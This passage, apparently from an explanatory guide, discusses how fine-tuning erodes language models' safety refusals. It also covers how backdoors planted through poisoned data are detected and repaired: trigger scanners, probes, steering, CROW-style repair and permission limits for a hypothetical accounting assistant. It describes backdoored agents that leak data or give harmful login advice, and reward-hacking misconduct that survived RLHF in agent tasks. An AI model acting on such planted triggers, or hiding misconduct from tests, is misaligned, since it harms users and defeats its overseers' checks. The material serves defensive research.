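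Other studies from 2026 also disagree about how much harmless data damages safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage from existing harmless datasets as comparatively modest in its tests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school maths problems, even with LoRA, though harmful data did more damage. A company can't assume that its model's refusals will survive or collapse, so it has to test the model.

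There is less evidence about commercial fine-tuning services. In 2024, OpenAI's checks disabled some of the models that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful answers. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues thanked OpenAI for access to fine-tuning without safety filters, so its ordinary service evidently has them. This doesn't show how often the filters stop harmful training, or whether they would detect that a customer's model was losing its refusals through training on harmless data. The measurements on Llama and Qwen don't show this either, because they didn't involve a commercial service.

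### Why the behaviour is still there

Ten examples seem far too few to teach a model how to answer hundreds of different harmful requests. More likely, the model could already answer them, and safety training had only made it respond differently.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for a route by which harmful behaviour could return in GPT-2 medium, a small and very old language model. They first located parts of the model that make toxic words more likely, then used DPO to reduce its toxicity. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

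The parts in question belong to the model's MLP layers, which repeatedly adjust its internal state as it processes text. If x is the state entering such a layer, the layer adds

Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a list of numbers that detects a pattern in the state. The function f turns the strength of the match into a multiplier for vᵢ, and the layer adds the result to the state. Some of the vᵢ make the model more likely to produce toxic words.

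DPO hardly changed those vᵢ. Instead, small changes throughout the model shifted x so that it matched the corresponding kᵢ less well. Suppose, for simplicity, that f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If x · kᵢ is 2, the layer adds 2vᵢ. If training then shifts x so that x · kᵢ becomes −0.5, the layer adds nothing, even though kᵢ and vᵢ are unchanged. Anything that shifts x back will also bring back the toxic words.

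Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text but left it in place, because reactivating the toxic parts made the model toxic again. The near-identical weights are weaker evidence on their own, since a short round of fine-tuning on almost anything would probably leave most weights nearly unchanged. The experiment tested swearing and insults in a model far simpler than a modern assistant, so it shows only one way that safety training can work.

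#### The first few tokens

Another explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose a harmful answer starts with a word of agreement, and safety training cuts the probability of that word from 0.9 to 0.001 but changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 900 times less likely, but if the first word appears, the rest is as likely to follow as before. Ordinary instruction data teaches a model to start answering at once, which could raise the probability of that first word again even if the data contains no harmful examples.

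*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) drew attention to this weakness and proposed protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages to extend the effect further into the answer. It measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Ordinary DPO averaged 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100, so some of its effect reaches well beyond the opening, but the staged version averaged 9.0. The staged models also resisted attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

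After harmless fine-tuning had undone models' refusals, Guo and colleagues made the models begin each answer with an apology. This cut the share of harmful requests answered from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, and the researchers did no further training, so the models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

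Retraining on a few safety examples also restored refusals. Ten examples brought the compliance rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also found that copying the internal state of the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That figure is less informative than it looks, because very little computation happens between the last layer and the choice of a token. Copying the last layer's state would therefore transfer most differences between two models, whatever caused them.

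This evidence is about refusals and toxic language, and planted backdoors may work differently. For example, safety training did not suppress the planted command in Hu and colleagues' agents, so there was no suppression for later training to undo. In a 2026 study by Lasnier and others, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, triggers that switched a model's language acted largely through the parts of the model that normally control which language it writes in. If other backdoors also use parts that the model needs for ordinary work, training cannot simply remove those parts, and may have to teach the model to ignore the trigger instead.

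### Were these models ever repaired?

A sceptic could say that the harmful behaviour never went away in many of these experiments. On this view, safety training failed rather than hiding the behaviour, and the researchers would have seen this immediately if they had tested the models more broadly.

This fits Hu and colleagues' results very well. Success on triggered prompts was as high after DPO and RL as before, and the model looked safe only when tested without the trigger. It also fits a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues trained as a warning about safety audits. With no training between the two tests, the model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests and to 63.3% when they added a trigger.

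The reward-hacking study is only partly an example of harmful behaviour returning. RLHF reduced misconduct in chat to zero, but much of the misconduct in agent tasks had never gone away. Anyone who tested only chat would have wrongly concluded that RLHF had removed the misconduct everywhere. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 good conversations, the repair also worked on code-like prompts, and the narrow test missed only a small amount of remaining harmful behaviour.

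The objection doesn't explain the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, so the models themselves had changed. Two of Guo and colleagues' models refused every request at first, but answered about 60% and 68% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A stronger test, such as supplying the first words of an answer, would probably have shown that the models were able to help all along, but their ordinary behaviour had been safe before fine-tuning.

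If safety training never removed the harmful behaviour, a company might find it before release by running more varied tests. If safety training did remove it, later training can still bring it back. No test of ordinary behaviour beforehand can rule out that return, so the company has to test again each time it changes the weights.

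## Testing and repairing a fine-tuned model

A company can test a fine-tuned model, scan its weights for a backdoor and repair any problems it finds. Tests are good at revealing faults that appear in ordinary use, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests. They seldom reveal a backdoor unless the company already suspects a particular trigger, so much of the research is about finding candidate triggers or repairing a model without one.

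### What a clean result means

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A company that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials would lower it to about 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

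The trials have to differ. If the accounting company's 300 questions are really ten questions, each worded 30 ways, they may count for little more than ten trials, which would only show that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The result also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose the trigger phrase appears in one customer message in 100,000 and produces the bad login advice 85% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.00085%, so the claim that it is below 1% is true. The company would need about 350,000 ordinary trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the company added the phrase to all 300 questions, it would see about 255 failures.

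### A test plan

#### Compare with the base model

The company should give the same prompts to the fine-tuned model and to its untouched copy of the base model, because this makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the base model answers 5 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 14. The totals alone could look like noise, but if the fine-tuned model answered ten requests that the base model refused, and refused only one that the base model answered, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided towards answering about 0.6% of the time.

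Researchers have also developed ways to compare a fine-tuned model's internals with the base model's. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions in which each layer's output has changed, and lists the words each direction makes more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the first ten.

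That is a way of scoring methods rather than a detection rate, because the researchers chose the target word in advance. A company would have to read the lists and notice the word without knowing it beforehand, and words such as "login" and "password" would probably not seem suspicious to anyone who had just trained an accounting assistant.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that two apparent detections were not real. A company can make a rough control by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on data it trusts. Even with a control, an attacker can prepare for a particular detection method, and none of the methods tested resisted every attempt at evasion.

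False alarms also depend heavily on the setting. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the method from *Watch the Weights* (2025) stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in that paper's own tests, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The same method flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks in *Malice in Agentland*. A company should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before relying on any such tool.

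Other comparisons use the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences in activations on the first few tokens of random text can reveal what a narrow fine-tune was about. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Like any comparison with the base model, these methods would miss a backdoor already present in the base model.

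#### Repeat the safety tests after every fine-tune

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so passing a safety test beforehand is weak evidence that the model will pass afterwards. The company should keep a fixed set of harmful requests for comparing versions. It should also keep a second set that it replaces regularly, because the fixed set will gradually become too easy if the company uses it to choose between training runs. The company should run the tests again after a repair, because a repair is further training or an edit to the weights.

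#### Test the agent at work

Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents scored normally on clean tests, and in Anthropic's reward-hacking models, the misconduct that survived RLHF appeared in agent tasks rather than chat. The accounting assistant therefore needs testing with its real instructions and tools, in an isolated copy of the company's systems.

The test should record what the agent says and what it does, including the commands it runs, its connections to outside servers, and its changes to files and settings. The company can also plant a fake password that no task requires. Any attempt to send it somewhere is then a clear failure, which avoids the trouble AI judges had telling leaks from legitimate transfers.

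#### Vary realistic details

Made-up test cases often reuse the same customer and date, so they could miss a backdoor that depends on the organisation's name, a file path or the year, as one of Bowen and colleagues' backdoors did. The company should take such details from its real systems and vary them between test cases.

If a test spreads 20 file paths evenly over 300 sessions, each path appears in 15 sessions, and any other path goes untested. A backdoor that one of the 20 paths triggers half the time would almost certainly appear. One triggered only 10% of the time would go undetected in about a fifth of such tests (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%).

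### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that searches for triggers automatically (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner needs only the model's files and does no training. It works in four steps.

1. It extracts memorised training text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. Backdoored models often write out something close to a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.
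2. It looks for repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It scores candidate triggers. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
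4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

#### How the scoring works

The score for a candidate x is an average over the ordinary prompts:

L(x) = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D

A lower score means a more suspicious candidate. The quantity A measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, so A is low.

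H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is:

H = −Σ p log p

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 8, or about 2.1. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to about 0.06. The scanner adds corrections for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

D is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

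The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight (0.6) for backdoors with a fixed reply and attention the most weight (0.6) for backdoors that produce insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would not know which weighting to use and might have to try both.

The last step also depends on the kind of backdoor. For fixed replies, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions and scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the proportion of answers with security holes.

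#### Why an approximate trigger is enough

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because variations of it often activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more tokens usually worked, but partial triggers worked less reliably in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

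Backdoors vary widely in how closely a phrase must match the trigger to activate them. Similar phrases rarely activated Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor. A company that has found part of a trigger should try several variations before ruling it out.

#### Results

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (88%) and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

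The detection figure is also limited because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted reply. They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across different models, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner would detect other backdoors.

In two of the five models that the scanner wrongly passed as clean, it failed to pick out the trigger from the extracted text. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the planted reply, a repeated insult, above the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious in at least two of these cases.

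#### Limits

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company can't use it on a model fine-tuned through a commercial service that keeps the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poison. The researchers trained each fixed-reply model on 2,600 examples, about 1,300 of them poisoned. The accounting company's data has 40 poisoned examples in 10,000. Forty may be enough to plant a backdoor but too few for the scanner to extract the trigger, and the study did not test such a low share.

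*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor activates when users write obsessively about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested free generation rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that triggers based on topics or attitudes are harder to extract than fixed phrases.

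The bad login advice could also be worded differently each time, so the scanner's similarity test might not detect it even if the trigger were among the candidates. The company would have to replace that test with one that counts answers containing advice to weaken security, which requires guessing the kind of harm in advance.

### Finding the trigger when the harm is known

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defenders can't avoid such guesses. Models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish, so a defender has to know which behaviour would be malicious. The first three steps of Microsoft's scanner need no such knowledge, but the last depends on what kind of change counts as suspicious.

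The trigger can be hard to find even when the defender knows the attacker's goal. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried several ways to recover the triggers. In one test, they added single tokens to harmful requests, trying 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. This revealed the planted word in several models, but many other tokens also made the models comply. Another method, which adjusts a prompt step by step to bring out the behaviour, found general ways around the refusals but never the planted trigger. Adding a measure of how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing raised the recovery rate to 42%.

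It was easier to tell that something was wrong. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoored models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their scores on a truthfulness test differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The backdoors were deliberately simple, and a careful attacker might leave fewer signs, but unexplained changes like these are a good reason to examine a model more closely.

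Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that are situations rather than particular words, again assuming that the defender knows the planted behaviour. Their tools, which tried to work out the trigger from the model's internal activity, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes and steering

Another approach is to leave the trigger unknown and detect from a model's internal activity that it is about to misbehave. In April 2024 Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately backdoored. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its state h at the end of each. The difference gave a direction:

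d = h(no) − h(yes)

The probe's score for a new prompt is h · d, which measures how far the model's state lies along that direction. Although neither the question nor the answers mentioned the trigger or the planted behaviour, a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time (an AUROC of 99.3%).

The result may depend more on those models than on probes in general. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the backdoor must have affected the models' internal activity very strongly. Anthropic suggested that this could be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

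A probe is also better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to testing one beforehand, because it reacts only when a trigger is present. But when triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of triggered messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one message in 100,000 contains the trigger, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

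In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use probe directions to switch backdoors off. They took 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters and applied steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state while it runs:

h′ = h + α · d

The constant α sets the strength and sign of the push. Directions built from Anthropic's questions did no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would rarely know the trigger.

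This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without helping to cause the misbehaviour. A company therefore can't assume that a direction that is good for detecting a backdoor will also work for repairing the model. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a company should test written answers too.

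### Repairs

The choice of repair depends mostly on whether the company knows the source of the poison, the trigger, the planted behaviour or none of these.

#### When the source is known

If the company knows which data is suspect, it can remove that data and fine-tune a clean base model again. This is the most dependable repair, but only if all the poisoned data is removed. Even 20 of the 40 poisoned conversations could be enough to plant the backdoor again, so it is usually sensible to drop everything from a suspect contributor, including examples that look harmless.

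#### When the trigger is known

With the trigger in hand, a company can write corrective examples that contain it. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. They take an ordinary prompt x, add the trigger t, and train the model to give the normal answer y, by minimising

−log p(y | t, x)

The training directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Training it to make the whole poisoned answer less likely could do more harm, because that answer may contain good material after the malicious part.

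An alternative is to edit the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares the model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary inputs to find a direction, then removes that direction from the weights. Doing this without safeguards also damaged refusals, because the backdoor overlapped with the directions that control them. Its edits are therefore designed to protect those directions. Hughes and colleagues, however, found that their backdoors seemed unrelated to the model's refusal direction. Because the two can overlap, refusals need testing again after such an edit.

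#### When only the harmful reply is known

A company may see a strange answer in its logs without knowing what triggered it. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples worked in this situation because they targeted the behaviour and did not contain the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* instead makes a substitute for the trigger, then trains the model to ignore the substitute.

The substitute trigger is a list of numbers placed before the prompt in place of words. Training first adjusts these numbers, with the model's weights fixed, until the model gives the known harmful reply. It then fixes the numbers and adjusts the weights until the model answers normally despite them. The hope is that the model will also stop responding to the real trigger. A variant requires knowing only the first token of the harmful reply.

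Li and colleagues report that this removed backdoors with little loss of ability. They tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (4 billion), with 5% of the training data poisoned. They assume that every harmful answer starts with the same words. This was true of the insult they planted, but polite login advice with no standard opening would be a much harder case.

#### When neither is known

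Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, need only 100 clean examples. They start from the observation that a model's internal state normally changes smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt jumps. If h_l is the state after layer l, they measure the roughness as the average over layers of

1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1})

Here cos is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A small change with a cosine of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the average, while a jump with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.4. CROW slightly alters the numbers that represent the input, in whichever way makes the changes between layers rougher. It then trains the model to keep them smooth despite this disturbance, while still giving good answers:

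total loss = ordinary training loss + α · roughness under disturbance

The constant α sets the weight given to smoothness. On models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the repair took less than four minutes on one GPU. The attackers had poisoned 500 of the 52,000 examples, which is much closer to the accounting company's situation than the data used in Microsoft's scanner tests.

The results were mostly very good. In one Llama 2 model with a backdoor that biased the tone of its answers, the attack success rate fell from 65% to 0.53%, while ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left it at 21.7%. In a 13-billion-parameter programming model, the rate fell from 73% to 3%.

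A backdoor that made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests was harder to remove. CROW lowered its success rate from 94.5% to 19.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 98.5%. Min and colleagues got it below 3% by increasing α, but they knew α had been too low only because they had the trigger and could measure how often the backdoor still worked. A company that doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure this, and might stop at 19.6% believing the model was clean.

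#### Methods reported in November 2026

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian press report (Antipov, 2026), describes three newer methods, one of which cleans a LoRA-style adapter by finding and removing the directions that carry the backdoor. This cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining, and preserved most of what the adapter had learned.

Another method adds several specialised blocks to the model during training and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developers switch off before release. In most tests, across four model families and three kinds of attack, the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. Developers have to use this method from the start, so they cannot use it to repair a finished model.

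The third method is for a defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model and train a different backdoor into each. Parts of the model that change in all of them, but not in control copies, probably help turn triggers into actions. The researchers suppress those parts and briefly fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. Antipov reports that this worked on several kinds of backdoor but gives no success rates. The method assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same parts of the model as the ones the researchers added.

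Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also repair adapters in *LoRA-Patch*, by realigning their directions with a base model the company trusts. They tested five attacks on three models, and building each patch took at most 20 seconds. Like Antipov's first method, this doesn't help if the base model is the source of the problem.

| Repair | What the company needs | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
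| Retraining | The suspect source and a clean base model | Depends on the data | No backdoor from the removed data |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | The trigger | 4B and 7B models, 5% poison | Reduced |
| *Simulate and Eliminate* | At least the start of the harmful reply | 4B and 7B models, 5% poison | Reduced |
| CROW | 100 clean examples | 7B and 13B models, about 1% poison | 65% to 0.53%; 94.5% to 19.6% before adjustment |
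| Adapter cleaning reported by Antipov | The adapter | Fine-tuned adapters | Nearly 100% to below 10% |
| LoRA-Patch | The adapter and a trusted base model | Three models, five attacks | Reduced |

A low rate of backdoored behaviour after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) makes this point about edits that remove a direction from an adapter. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. If a company knows the trigger, it should test the repaired model on at least 300 varied prompts containing the trigger, then fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test again. Retraining from a clean base is preferable if the company can afford it, because the company then has much less to prove.

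### What the accounting company should do

Suppose the accounting company has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its 10,000 conversations, finished the ordinary tests and run a scanner like Microsoft's. The company's next step depends on the result.

#### The scan is clean

A clean scan should change the company's opinion only a little. If it thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.12%. But the 88% comes from tests with fixed replies and heavily poisoned data. If the scanner catches only 20% of backdoors like the login advice, the chance falls only to about 0.8%.

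If the model has also passed the tests for refusals and agent behaviour, the company can release it with limited permissions. The company should keep the dataset, the base model and the training settings, and repeat the tests and the scan after the next fine-tune.

#### The scan is suspicious

A scan result is suspicious if a candidate trigger changes the model's answers without doing anything obviously harmful, or if it scores close to the threshold for a backdoor. This can happen with a clean model. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' clean Llama 2 models, a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that it nearly counted as a backdoor.

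The company should delay the release and test the candidate directly. It can ask 300 questions about logins, payments and tax, with and without the phrase and several variations of it, and compare the answers. It should run the same test on the base model and search the 10,000 conversations for the phrase. If the phrase comes from a standard greeting and has no effect on the advice, it is probably a false alarm. If it appears in a few dozen conversations from one contractor, someone who knows the subject should read all of that contractor's work.

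#### The scan is positive

If the phrase reliably produces bad advice, the company should not release the model. If the model is already in use, the company should withdraw it or return to a version from before it was trained on the suspect data. Blocking the phrase is not enough, since variations of it may also produce bad advice.

The company should next try the phrase on the untouched base model. If that model also gives the bad advice, the company needs a different one. Otherwise, the cause is probably in the company's own data. If all 40 poisoned conversations came from a contractor who wrote 500, the company should set aside all 500, fine-tune the base model again on the remaining 9,500, and repeat every test. Getting no bad advice in 300 varied questions containing the phrase would suggest that the rate on such questions is below about 1%. The company should also check its logs for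 customers who received the bad advice, and keep the contractor's files for investigators.

If the company can't retrain, it can write corrective examples containing the phrase and its variations. This repair is weaker because the contractor may have planted another trigger that nobody has found.

#### Limiting permissions

A backdoor could remain whatever the scan shows, so the company should limit what the assistant can do. Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) argues that these limits have to hold even when the model makes a harmful request. The software that carries out the model's requests therefore has to block harmful ones. Telling the model in its prompt not to change bank details is not enough, because a backdoored model may ignore the instruction.

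The actions that researchers have planted in agents, such as leaking data and running an attacker's script, suggest what to restrict first:

- Records: the assistant can read only the account of the customer it is talking to.
- Settings: it cannot change passwords, login methods or bank details.
- Payments: it can prepare a payment, but an employee has to approve it.
- Connections: it can reach only the company's own servers and a short list of others.
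- Programs: it cannot install or run anything it downloads.
- Credentials: passwords and access keys stay in separate software that the assistant cannot read.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. An employee who has to confirm 200 routine payments a day will soon stop checking them, so the company might require approval only for large payments and new recipients, and put a fixed daily limit on the rest.

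None of these limits prevents the assistant from telling a customer to switch off two-step login. For a few subjects where bad advice would be dangerous, the company's software can replace the model's answer with a fixed one written by an employee. The company could also show a warning on the login settings page whenever someone tries to switch off two-step login. The customer would then see the warning even if the software hadn't recognised the subject of the conversation.
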